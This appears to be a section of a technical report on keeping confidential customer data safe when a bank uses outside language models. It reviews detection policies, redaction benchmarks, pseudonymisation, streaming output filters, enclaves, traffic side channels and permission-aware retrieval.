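Software can apply norms only if someone writes them down. In policy-conditioned detection, a language model receives a text together with a written confidentiality policy and judges whether the text breaks that policy. A bank can change what the detector looks for by editing the policy, without retraining a model. It can also write several policies, as the payments company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* does, with one for each use, because data sensitivity and tolerance for false alarms differ between uses.

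*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested this approach on prompts to coding assistants. Its policy is a 106-line text file with instructions, eight categories of sensitive content, decision rules and 12 examples. The model answers "allow", "block" or "review", using "review" for text whose sensitivity depends on missing context. If the model takes too long or returns an unusable answer, the system blocks the prompt.

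The final test used 927 synthetic prompts, 368 of which the detector should have stopped. It caught 355 (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless prompts (3.0%). When the researchers replaced the policy with a one-line instruction to classify the prompt, the same model caught only 60.1%. Irrelevant text of the same length as the policy did no better, so the improvement came from the policy's content.

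The share caught also depended on the model. With the same policy, Ministral 8B caught 89.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86.4% and Llama 3.1 8B caught 64.1%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% for the four models, which excludes Llama's 64.1%.

The 96.5% is weak evidence that the detector would catch a merger plan. Only 298 of the 982 sensitive prompts in the whole collection were about confidential business matters, and many of those carried a marking such as "internal only". The other 684 contained credentials or personal data, or tried to manipulate the detector. The most useful single edit to the policy was a rule about Korean confidentiality markings, which a keyword search could largely have handled. Four of the 13 prompts the detector missed contained unmarked business data. Park and colleagues also judged each prompt separately, so the detector could not use anything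 the user had written earlier.

A more capable model may still not reliably judge whether information is confidential in context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that larger models and deeper reasoning have not solved this problem for assistants that work from company documents, and that small variations can change a model's judgement.

Sadia and colleagues object that letting a model judge each disclosure gives no formal guarantee that the result follows the policy. They propose using the model only to translate the policy into database rules, which a person can check in advance and the database then enforces on every query. In their hospital example, a researcher on an approved HIV study could ask how many patients got worse on a new drug, but a budget analyst could not. Their system leaked nothing when the translation was correct, but the best models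 reached an F1 of only 89% at translating, so someone would need to check the rules carefully. Software must also turn the documents into database tables first, which is more practical for medical records than for a live chat.

### Can a reader still work it out?

A detector can mask every name in a document and still leave the secret obvious. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *REDACBENCH*, therefore tested whether a reader could infer a fact from the redacted text. Their collection, published in March 2026, contains 514 texts written by people: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. It also has 187 confidentiality policies, which protect information ranging from instructors' names to strategic business plans.

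The researchers broke the texts down into 8,053 propositions, each a small piece of information that a reader could infer. If an author mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the author works there. Two annotators corrected a language model's first attempt at listing the propositions and marking which policies each one would violate. After a system has redacted a text, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which propositions a reader could still infer. This gives two scores:

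security = sensitive propositions removed / all sensitive propositions

utility = harmless propositions kept / all harmless propositions

One Enron email recommends an employee for an award. The masked version removes her name, but anyone in that office would still know who she was, because it describes how she held the scheduling group together for about two months, working seven days a week, while a colleague was on personal leave.

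Jeon and colleagues tested 11 language models, asking each first to mask the sensitive words and then to rewrite the text in more general terms. They also redacted the collection by hand at three levels of severity.

| Method | Sensitive propositions removed | Harmless propositions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, range across 11 models | 35.9–51.6% | 72.8–85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rewriting twice | 68.5% | 55.8% |
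| GPT-5-mini, rewriting twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Researchers by hand, lightest | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| Researchers by hand, heaviest | 72.6% | 57.5% |

GPT-5-mini removed the most sensitive information, but also most of the harmless content. The lightest manual version removed more sensitive information than any masking system and kept about as much harmless content as the best of them. People can therefore make a better tradeoff than these models did, although the researchers had the advantage of having designed the test. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

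The percentages depend heavily on which model judges the texts. For texts masked by GPT-4.1, security was 36.4% and utility was 82.0% when GPT-4.1-mini judged them, but 86.6% and 36.8% when GPT-5 did. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to stronger models requiring more evidence to conclude that a reader could infer something. They found error rates below 3% for GPT-4.1-mini, but they tested it on original texts and texts with the supporting evidence removed, which are easier to judge than a half-redacted email. The methods ranked in the same order whichever model judged them, so the finding that rewriting removes more than masking is more reliable than any single percentage.

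In a further experiment, closer to a live conversation, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-nano each text in short pieces, so that it had to redact early sentences before receiving later ones. Security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, which they attribute to the missing later context. But utility rose from 52.6% to 60.9%, so the model may also have become more lenient in general. The bank's assistant would face the same difficulty if the customer wrote "It's every third Tuesday" and mentioned chemotherapy two messages later.

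### What people choose to redact

Jeon and colleagues' annotators discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. *REDACTIONBENCH*, a similarly named test by Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (June 2026), measured the disagreement instead. The researchers, who work at the security company A10 Networks, labelled 200 documents, about half of them based on real forms, letters and records. They marked items that should always be redacted, such as access keys, as mandatory, and marked items as contextual if whether to redact them depends on information outside the document.

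They then asked 85 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to redact passages from some of these documents. The participants did not know how the researchers had labelled the items. They redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual ones, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. Contextual items have no single right answer, so the 47.7% shows that the participants had no shared rule, not that they did badly.

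The average redaction rate of 47.7% for contextual items could mean that everyone was guessing, or that people held firm but opposite views. Some participants redacted nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any, which suggests that their attitudes differed. But if each person had independently had a 47.7% chance of redacting each item, two people would have disagreed about it 2 × 0.477 × 0.523 = 50% of the time. They actually disagreed 33% of the time, so on many items most people leaned the same way. The disagreement rate for mandatory items was 18%. Some participants started from passages that the researchers had already partly redacted, which influenced them slightly, so the rates do not purely reflect their own views.

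The researchers also tested 35 detectors and language models, using a measure they call the R-Score:

R-Score = coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + penalties)

Suppose a letter has four mandatory items, and a detector covers three of them fully and half of the fourth, for a coverage of 3.5. It also masks part of a harmless passage, which adds a penalty of 1, and covers 60% of a contextual item, which adds a penalty of 0.4 for the uncovered part. The score is 3.5 / (4 + 1 + 0.4), or about 0.65. If the detector masked a whole harmless passage between two items, the penalty would be 2 instead of 1.

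| Model or group | Mean score, all 200 documents | Mean score, 48 documents from the user study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Participants' majority choices | – | 0.77 |

The four general language models redacted with file-editing tools. They matched or beat the participants' majority choices, but this comparison covers only ordinary prose and forms, because the user study left out code, computer logs and similar files. Logs were especially hard, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.44 and Privacy Filter 0.23. On financial documents, which are more relevant to the bank's assistant, GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 and Privacy Filter 0.60.

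Privacy Filter's 0.58 looks terrible next to its F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, but the two numbers measure different things. Part of the gap is arithmetic. If a detector either covers an item completely or misses it, and each false alarm costs 1, the R-Score is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. F1 counts correct detections twice, in both the numerator and the denominator, so the same performance gives

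F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

An R-Score of 0.58 would then correspond to an F1 of about 0.73. The conversion is rough because the R-Score also gives partial credit and the published figure is an average over documents. The test material probably explains much of the remaining gap. The median document in this collection has 108 labelled items, compared with three to seven in three widely used synthetic collections, and the labels follow different definitions.

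The R-Score also barely measures contextual judgement. A detector loses no points for leaving a contextual item alone or for masking it exactly. Except in documents with no mandatory items, a detector that masks every contextual item exactly therefore gets the same score as one that masks none. This is reasonable for items on which people disagree, but it means that even a perfect score would not show that a model could keep the hospital stay from the marketing department. Brynjólfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the user's question, the conversation history and the system prompt.

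### Errors that a better detector cannot fix

If the bank tests a detector on contextual items labelled by one employee, and its employees disagree as often as the participants did, a detector that perfectly reproduced another employee's judgement would be marked wrong on about a third of them. A better model might barely reduce the error rate, because nobody has decided what the right answers are.

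A written policy should reduce the disagreement, though the study did not test this. Participants were told only to think about what was sensitive in that type of document. But a policy can still leave most of the decision open. One policy in Jeon and colleagues' collection protects all "strategic business, financial, operational, legal, and diplomatic information", which could cover nearly every email a bank sends. Two careful readers, or two language models, might apply it quite differently.

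The bank also can't simply copy its norms from an existing source. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that existing tools tend to use fixed norms taken from legal codes, surveys or their authors' judgement. It argues that laws do not always match what people consider proper, and that surveys of individual preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that preferences also vary between people in the same situation. One customer may want her branch to know she has been in hospital so it will be patient about a late payment, while another would be horrified. The bank could let each customer choose, which would make consent the transmission principle.

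Before adjusting its detector, the bank could ask several employees to label the same sample of prompts using the policy. If they agree with one another but not with the detector, the detector needs work. If they disagree with one another, someone with the authority should settle the case and add it to the policy as an example. Park and colleagues refined their policy with only about 15 minutes of work and ten added lines, but the bank may need longer because its compliance and marketing departments would have to agree on the wording.

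## Blocking, masking or rewriting confidential text

Once a detector has flagged a card number in the customer's message, the bank could block the message, remove the number, replace the number with something else, or keep the whole request away from the outside model. The table compares these options for a message complaining about a double charge.

| Action | What the model receives | What the customer gets | How it fails |
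|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Whatever she decides to send | A notice, then a normal answer | She ignores the notice |
| Block | Nothing | A refusal, ideally with a reason | A false alarm stops a harmless request |
| Mask | "my card [CARD]" | An answer without the number | The model can't tell two masked cards apart |
| Pseudonymise and restore | "my card [CARD-1]" | An answer with the number put back | The model alters the stand-in, or needs the real number |
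| Generalise | "one of my cards" | A less specific answer | The answer depends on the missing detail |
| Rewrite | A new version of her message without the confidential facts | An answer to the new version | The new version changes her meaning or leaves a clue |
| Use a local model | The full message, on the bank's own machines | An answer from what may be a weaker model | The detector misses the number, so the message goes to the outside model anyway |

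### Warning, blocking and masking

SafeGPT, the guardrail by Desai and colleagues, blocks high-risk prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones, and redacts low-risk items automatically. It determines the risk by searching for patterns such as access keys, running a model trained to recognise names and internal projects, and comparing the prompt with a map of the company's own documents. Separate checks cover the language model's response. In the paper's example, an engineer seeking help with an error pastes an access key, and SafeGPT blocks the prompt and explains why. The engineer then replaces the key with a placeholder and gets help.

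The measurements support the patterns more than the rest of the design. Of 60 synthetic prompts containing personal data, the full system missed 18 and patterns alone missed 20. Removing the patterns from the full system raised the misses to 51, while removing the name recogniser or the document map changed nothing. On prompts containing internal business information, where Desai and colleagues expect these two components to help more, patterns alone had the same recall as the full system and flagged only half of the harmless prompts. The paper also reports an end-to-end test with no leaks, which is hard to reconcile with 18 misses out of 60. These figures measure detection, so they don't show whether blocking, warning or redacting works best.

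*PromptShield* (Keleş, 2026) also makes the response to a prompt depend on the employee's role. A small classifier on the employee's computer labels each prompt safe, risky or confidential, and a policy for that role then allows it, adds a warning or blocks it. In tests, prompts from human resources often led to warnings, while research and development had the highest share of blocks. The classifier labelled 73% of 435 new prompts correctly. It rarely missed a confidential prompt and mostly confused safe prompts with risky ones, which would lead to needless or missing warnings. Employees who get many needless warnings probably stop reading them.

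Commercial filters may offer fewer choices. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes two modes for handling personal data in Amazon's cloud service, blocking the whole request or replacing each item with a tag. LiteLLM, a gateway that can call Amazon's filter, can't rewrite the text of an attached document, according to its *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation. A rule that would mask something in a document therefore blocks the request instead. A customer who attaches her bank statement could be refused, although the same text typed into the chat would have gone through with the card number masked.

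### Replacing the card number and putting it back

If a filter masks every card as [CARD], the model can't tell the customer's credit card from her debit card. Pseudonymisation avoids this by giving each value its own stand-in. Suppose the customer is called Clara Reyes and her card has Visa's test number. The bank's software replaces both values and keeps a mapping table:

| Stand-in | Real value |
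|---|---|
| [NAME-1] | Clara Reyes |
| [CARD-1] | 4111 1111 1111 1111 |

The text then changes as follows:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original message | I'm Clara Reyes. Northgate Shoes charged my card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice on 3 March. |
| Text sent | I'm [NAME-1]. Northgate Shoes charged my card [CARD-1] twice on 3 March. |
| Response | Thank you, [NAME-1]. I can dispute the second charge to [CARD-1]. |
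| Restored response | Thank you, Clara Reyes. I can dispute the second charge to 4111 1111 1111 1111. |

The outside model receives neither her name nor her card number. If the model calls the program that opens account files, the bank's software must restore the number in that call too. But the software shouldn't restore the number everywhere, because if the model drafted a letter to the shop, the letter would then contain the full card number.

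Restoration fails if the model alters a stand-in. For example, if the response mentions "the second charge to Card 1", software that searches for [CARD-1] won't find it, and the customer will see "Card 1" instead of the real value. The software could accept near matches, but it might then replace a stand-in that the model invented with a real value that doesn't belong there. *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a stand-in only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks, and leaves anything else unchanged.

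Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, measured how often software could replace the stand-ins in a model's response with the original values. Two small language models wrote summaries and reply letters based on synthetic contracts, medical summaries and other documents. In an early round, the software failed to restore some stand-ins that came back with a bracket missing, so Beskorovainyi changed it to accept them. The final version restored at least 99% of stand-ins across 760 responses in UK English. The rate for names in Russian was only 94.6%, mainly because Russian surnames change their endings with the grammar of the sentence and the software produced wrong forms. The test did not check whether each value returned to the right place, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

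Missed values were a bigger problem than lost stand-ins. On 1,000 synthetic UK documents, the best existing tool left at least one whole value readable in 58% of them. The tool may still have caught nearly everything, because each document contained about 26 values. If a tool catches 97% of values and its misses are independent, the share of documents with at least one miss is

1 − 0.97²⁶ = 55%

To keep this share below 2%, the tool would have to catch more than 99.9% of values. Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value readable in only 0.2% of the test documents, but those came from the same generator as the documents used to develop it, and Beskorovainyi did not test it on real documents.

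*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) uses realistic stand-ins instead of tags, such as replacing a name with another plausible name. The text stays natural, but failures become harder to notice. A customer who reads "[NAME-1]" knows that something has gone wrong, but one the assistant calls "Julia Novak" may think the bank has opened someone else's file.

### Tasks that need the real value

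If Clara asks whether she has typed her card number correctly, a model that receives [CARD-1] can't check it. A realistic replacement number could lead the model to give her the wrong answer, which is worse. Elmahallawy and colleagues replace card numbers using format-preserving encryption, which uses a secret key to turn the digits into a different number of the same length and the same key to reverse the change. Their method doesn't preserve the check digit, so about nine in ten replacements would fail the Luhn check. Even a model that did the check correctly would then usually tell Clara that her valid number was wrong. The bank can avoid this by running the check before it replaces the number and adding the result to the prompt, for example "[CARD-1] passes the Luhn check".

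Dates need similar care. Suppose Clara noticed the charge of 3 March on 10 March, and the bank accepts complaints for 60 days. If the software replaces each date independently, the complaint may appear to come years after the charge, or before it. Elmahallawy and colleagues' method can instead shift every date in a document by the same secret number of days. A shift of 200 days turns the two dates into 19 September and 26 September, which are still a week apart. Both dates may then be in the future, so the software can also shift the current date given in the prompt.

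*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures with amounts of money. In one economics question, a euro cost $1.36 yesterday and costs $1.40 today. After the researchers' software replaced both amounts with numbered placeholders, the model's answer was that the euro had lost value.

The study tested five models from 2024 on 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, with and without stand-ins. With stand-ins, GPT-4o mini's score fell by about 7 percentage points on average, mostly because of one benchmark, RGB, where it dropped from 0.80 to 0.32. Its average loss on the other ten was under 3 points. In RGB, the model answers from retrieved documents, as the bank's assistant does, so RGB is probably the most relevant benchmark here.

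A bank would probably lose less than this because the researchers' software replaced far more than a bank would. The RGB questions contained about 35 different items each, and the software even replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. The bank would leave the shop's name, the date of the charge and the refund policy unchanged.

The type of replacement also mattered. On MUSR, a multi-step reasoning test, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, close to its score on the original text. It scored 0.58 with general labels such as "[CITY]" and 0.52 when the same mark replaced every item. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. Scores fell more on average for the more capable models, which Deußer and colleagues take as a sign that these models rely more on specific names. But the weakest model scored close to zero on two of the benchmarks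 even with the original text, so its scores there had little room to fall.

### The mapping table as a new secret

Clara's mapping table lists her name next to her card number and labels both, so a thief who steals it doesn't have to search through a conversation to find them. A thief who also obtains the provider's logs can restore the full conversation. If the bank stored these tables for every customer, it would have a database of the information it was trying to hide.

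The bank could delete each table when the chat ends, but it then couldn't restore a saved response if Clara returned a week later. Elmahallawy and colleagues accept this limitation. Their software keeps the table for names on the user's device and erases it after the session. Card numbers need no table because the key can decrypt them, but the key needs the same protection as a table.

Their software also uses new keys for each session. If Clara always had the same stand-in, the provider could link all her conversations and build a history of her finances without knowing her name.

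In the main test, the software detected 97.9% of personal data and protected 95.2% of what it detected. These figures suggest that about 7% of the personal data left the device unchanged, and that the software had detected most of this data but not replaced it. For example, it does not replace dates without a year.

### Generalising and rewriting

Generalising the name of an illness to "a medical problem" reveals less than the name but gives the model more information than a stand-in such as [ILLNESS-1], which may tell it too little. However, a vague statement invites questions. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that wrote messages on a user's behalf, such as asking for time off when the user has a job interview elsewhere. After two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions, the share of private facts that another model could guess exactly had risen by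 11.8 percentage points for generalised messages and 8.3 points for messages that left the fact out.

Xiao and colleagues prefer what they call pseudonymisation, in which the model gives a plausible false reason. With this method, exact guesses rose by only 3.9 points. But leaving the fact out still revealed the least overall for all seven models, and the false reason did better in the combined score mainly because it produced more useful messages. Giving a false reason also means lying to the recipient, which a bank could hardly allow. The study did not test prompts sent to a provider, but the same problem could arise there if the model receives only "a medical problem" and Clara reveals what kind in answer to a follow-up question.

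Rewriting can remove clues spread over several sentences. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, it removed more confidential information than masking did, but also much more of the harmless content. A rewritten complaint might lose the dates or amounts that the bank needs to investigate it.

### Filtering on the device, at a gateway or at the provider

The same filter protects against different people depending on where it runs.

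| Location | What the filter receives | What has already left |
|---|---|---|
| The person's device | What the person types or attaches, but not the documents that the application adds later | Nothing |
| The company's gateway to the provider | The whole prompt, including retrieved documents and tool results, and the response | The text has left the device but not the company |
| The provider | The whole prompt and response | The full text has left the company |

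A filter on the device protects text earliest, but anyone who controls the device may be able to switch it off. It also can't mask the fraud team's note about the shop, because the application adds that note to the prompt on the bank's own servers. A gateway can mask the note, but only in traffic that passes through it, which excludes anything an employee pastes into a chatbot on a personal phone outside the gateway.

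If the bank rents its gateway, the text also reaches another company before any masking. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes such a service, which checks prompts and responses for confidential data and flags or blocks those that contain it. The service also checks values passed to and from tools if they appear in the text of the request or response. It doesn't decode images or attached files, so a photograph of a bank card would pass unchecked.

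A filter at the provider can keep the card number away from the model and perhaps out of some logs, but the provider has already received it. This may be enough for a bank that trusts its provider and mainly wants to keep customers' data out of responses. The bank could also filter in more than one place, masking card numbers on the device and checking retrieved documents at the gateway.

### Checking a response while it appears

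Most chatbots stream their responses, displaying the text as the model produces it. This makes output checks difficult because the first part of a secret may already be on the screen before the secret is complete. Suppose a bug puts another customer's 16-digit card number into Clara's response. The guardrail can't run the Luhn check until it has the last digit. By then Clara has the first 15, and anyone who knows the formula can calculate the last one from them, so blocking the rest of the response does little to protect the number.

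The safest solution is to hold back the whole response until the guardrail has checked it. Cloudflare's gateway does this when response checking is on. If the model takes 12 seconds to write the response, the customer waits at least 12 seconds before the first word appears. The gateway can also store responses and reuse them for identical requests. It doesn't check stored responses again, so if the bank tightens its rules, customers may keep receiving an old response that breaks the new rules until the stored copy expires.

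AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for filtering a streamed response. By default, the filter holds back the response in groups of one or more pieces and releases each group after checking it. A secret split across two groups might get through unless the checks overlap. In the other mode, the filter sends every piece immediately and checks in the background, so it can stop only what comes after a violation. AWS doesn't support masking in this mode, since the filter can't mask text that the customer already has. LiteLLM's gateway has a similar setting that lets the response through and only audits it.

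A developer could instead delay the text by a fixed number of characters. A delay of 30 characters would be enough for a card number, even with spaces between the digits, but not for a merger plan, which may become recognisable only after several sentences.

### When the model needs the real text

Some tasks can't work with stand-ins, such as comparing two handwritten versions of a customer's signature or judging whether a medical letter supports an insurance claim. The bank can run a model on its own machines for these tasks so that the text never reaches a provider, although the bank's administrators and logs may still expose it. Local models don't need a data centre. Beskorovainyi ran both test models on one Apple computer with 24 GB of memory, though the study measured whether stand-ins survived, not the quality of the letters.

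The bank could save money by using the local model only for flagged messages, but any secret the detector missed would then go to the outside model.

If no model except a provider's is good enough, the provider can run it in a hardware enclave. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so the machine's administrators and other software can't read it. A large model also needs graphics processors with the same protection, because they do most of the computation.

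Attestation lets the bank check the enclave before sending anything. The processor computes a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. The bank compares this hash with the hash of a version it trusts, then sends the prompt through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. If the hardware works as designed, the provider's staff can't read the prompt, and the bank knows which program will process it.

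But the hash doesn't show that the program is safe. If the program copies every prompt to an ordinary log, attestation only confirms that this is the program running. Someone the bank trusts has to examine the code, and again after every update. The bank also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken the protection of several generations of such chips, in some cases by attaching equipment to the memory, which a provider's own staff have the physical access to do. An enclave also can't protect text that the model passes to an outside tool. Elmahallawy and colleagues mention an earlier system that relied on trusted hardware, and designed theirs to work without it.

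### Identifying people from what remains

Pseudonymisation removes Clara's name and card number from her message but leaves the fact that Northgate Shoes charged someone twice on 3 March. An employee of the shop could probably work out who she is. The provider has no access to the shop's records, but it might learn much more from a longer conversation about her job, her town and her children.

Language models have made this kind of identification easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that publicly available models linked pseudonymous online accounts to real people, and concludes that the risk grows with each detail a person posts. A chat about one payment contains far fewer details than years of posts, but the difference shrinks if a provider can link all of a customer's chats.

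Stronger rewriting makes people harder to identify from a text but removes more of its useful content. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) presents AURA, a method that repeatedly tests whether a person is still identifiable and rewrites the text accordingly. Depending on the setup, 0 to 7 of 53 people remained identifiable, and the texts kept 72% to 76% of their usefulness by the paper's measure. Masking with Presidio and a single rewrite by a language model kept more of the useful content but left more people identifiable. AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and a more capable model might identify more people.

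### Inferring the topic from encrypted traffic

Masking confidential text doesn't prevent someone on the same Wi-Fi network as a user from observing the size and timing of the user's encrypted data packets. The observer can't read the messages. But encryption barely changes the length of a text, so when a response arrives a word or two at a time, the packet sizes and pauses form a pattern that depends on what the model is writing.

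McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers recorded encrypted responses from 28 models to 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least 20% of these conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering.

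This projection is weaker than it sounds. The published percentages suggest that the test included only about 2,340 harmless conversations and that the classifier happened to raise no false alarms on them. One false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to under 5%. The researchers advise interpreting the projection cautiously. Still, the classifiers clearly distinguished questions on the topic from other questions, and they improved with more data in an extended test on one model.

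Microsoft's November 2025 announcement, *Whisper Leak*, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a response, which hides the length of the words. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that other providers declined to act or did not reply.

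Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service, although the researchers' score for it there fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. This score averages precision over all levels of recall, so it depends on how common the target topic is. In the main collection, 10,000 of about 21,700 conversations concerned money laundering, a far larger share than an eavesdropper would encounter. Microsoft's conclusion may therefore be right for the attacks it tested, but the researchers say that better methods could change it. Sending several words at once and adding fake packets also reduced the risk but did not remove it, and fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic.

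A provider's fix may not protect the bank's customers. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, says that the random text is on by default but that developers can turn it off to save bandwidth. The random text protects the connection between OpenAI and the bank. The eavesdropper on Clara's Wi-Fi observes the connection between the bank and her phone, where the bank must add its own protection. Many applications probably don't have any. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of building such applications and found full protection in only one. They recovered on average about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations from encrypted traffic alone, although their method requires the eavesdropper to have access to the same application.

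More recent work shows that encrypted traffic can still reveal what kind of request a user made. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six kinds of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. But they used only 60 different prompts and ran the models themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the providers' fixes work.

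Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that doesn't stream responses. If the bank already holds back each response until its guardrail has checked it, the customer gets most of the benefit of not streaming. An eavesdropper can then observe roughly how long the response is and how long it took, but not the pattern of individual words.

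## Limiting what a response may draw on

Masking can keep confidential text from an outside provider, but it doesn't determine which customer may receive that text. Suppose Clara asks whether other people have had trouble with Northgate Shoes. The bank's search program runs under its own account, which can open every complaint, and it finds one from another customer, Daniel Moss. His address and overdraft then go into the prompt for Clara's question. Clara has no right to open his file, but the assistant has opened it on her behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them.

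### Why instructions and output filters come too late

The bank could write "do not reveal other customers' data" in the system prompt, and the model would probably comply almost every time. But if 500,000 prompts a year contained other customers' files and the model ignored the instruction once in every 10,000 prompts (both numbers are invented), it would expose someone's data 50 times. If the search never fetches Daniel's file, the model can't reveal it, however Clara words her question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that fetch documents for a model, observes that permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has the text.

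An output filter usually has no record of what the person asking is allowed to read. If Clara is asking, a card number in the response is fine if the card is hers and a breach if it is Daniel's, and a filter that receives only the text can't distinguish the two. If the bank also gives the filter a list of Clara's cards, it can catch Daniel's number, but it would still miss "another customer near you is overdrawn". By the time the filter runs, Daniel's file has also reached the model's host and probably the log.

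A language model could compare each response with the user's permissions, but it would make mistakes. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a system in which language models check requests and responses against the user's role. The system was right 85% of the time on synthetic data, which the researchers consider too low for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, concludes that checking access late is far riskier than checking it early. In one study it covers, the recall of a confidentiality filter fell to 74.35% when users' questions did not name the project. The search has to respect Clara's permissions, but the bank should still keep an output filter because it may catch a mistake in the search.

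### Searching only the files the user may open

The search program first needs the user's identity. The gateway has already checked Clara's login, so it can attach a signed token with her identity to the request, and every program behind it can check that token. The programs must not take her identity from the conversation, because she could type that she is Daniel. They also must not take it from an account number that the model fills in when it calls a tool. RAND relays advice that guessing or altering such a number should not give anyone access.

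RAND also describes relationship-based access control, in which permission depends on how a person is connected to a resource. This suits the bank's customers better than roles do, because Clara and Daniel share the role "customer" but need access to different files. A rule that customers may open files for accounts they hold gives each of them the right ones.

The program then has to apply these permissions to the search. Search programs for language models usually cut documents into passages and rank them by how closely they match the question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways of restricting the results:

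| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before ranking | Each passage carries its access attributes, and the program searches only passages open to the user | A policy change can require an update to every passage |
| Separate stores | Restricted documents have their own store, which other users' searches never touch | Documents need duplicates, and the number of stores grows quickly |
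| Filter after the search | The program searches everything, then drops what the user may not read | A single failed filter exposes the forbidden passages |

In the book's example, an insurance officer may open claims in her queue but not other claims in the files. The system filters documents before ranking them, filters again afterwards as a backup, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate store.

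Filtering only after the search can also make answers worse. If the program keeps the ten best matches and nine belong to other customers, the filter leaves Clara with one passage, even though more of her transactions may have ranked just below the top ten. Filtering before ranking gives her the ten best passages she is allowed to read.

Some databases can enforce the rule themselves through row-level security, which adds the permission condition to every query. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test of 1,000 queries in which this reduced leaks between organisations sharing a system from 0.2% to zero. That is a difference of about two leaks, which could be chance. A better reason to use row-level security is that it covers queries a programmer forgot to protect. It can't correct a wrong access list, though, so if someone files Daniel's complaint under Clara's account, the database will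 let her read it.

### Old permissions, stored answers and summaries

A search index often holds a copy of each document's access list, and the copy can be out of date. If a support agent moves to marketing at noon and the index updates at midnight, she can search customers' complaints for another 12 hours. The application can prevent this by checking her current permissions for each selected passage in the original file system, just before it sends the passages to the model. Checking ten passages takes little time, whereas checking millions on every search might be too slow. If the file system doesn't respond, the application should leave the passage out.

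A passage can also remain in a conversation after the user loses permission to read it. If the agent opened a complaint on Monday and continues the same chat after her move, the complaint's text is still in the prompt. The application should therefore repeat the permission check when she returns, and remove the passage and any earlier response that used it.

Some gateways store answers and reuse them for identical requests, which requires similar care. If Clara and Daniel both ask "What is my balance?", they need different answers. The bank could store personal answers separately for each customer and share only answers based on public documents, such as those about opening hours. For staff, it could record the sources of each stored answer and reuse the answer only if the next person is allowed to read all of them.

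Summaries are harder to control because they are new documents. Suppose a program summarises all complaints about each shop every night and saves the summaries in a folder open to all staff. Daniel's overdraft may then be in a file that the whole bank can read, although nobody changed the permissions on his complaint. The summary needs the restrictions of all the complaints it came from.

### Labels that follow the text

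Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called FIDES. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. Before a tool sends anything out, ordinary software compares that list with the recipients.

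Suppose an employee asks the bank's assistant to summarise a complaint and a note from the fraud team. Ana, Bilal and Carmen may read the complaint, while Bilal, Carmen and Dev may read the note. Only people on both lists may read the summary:

{Ana, Bilal, Carmen} ∩ {Bilal, Carmen, Dev} = {Bilal, Carmen}

The email tool may send the summary only if

recipients ⊆ permitted readers

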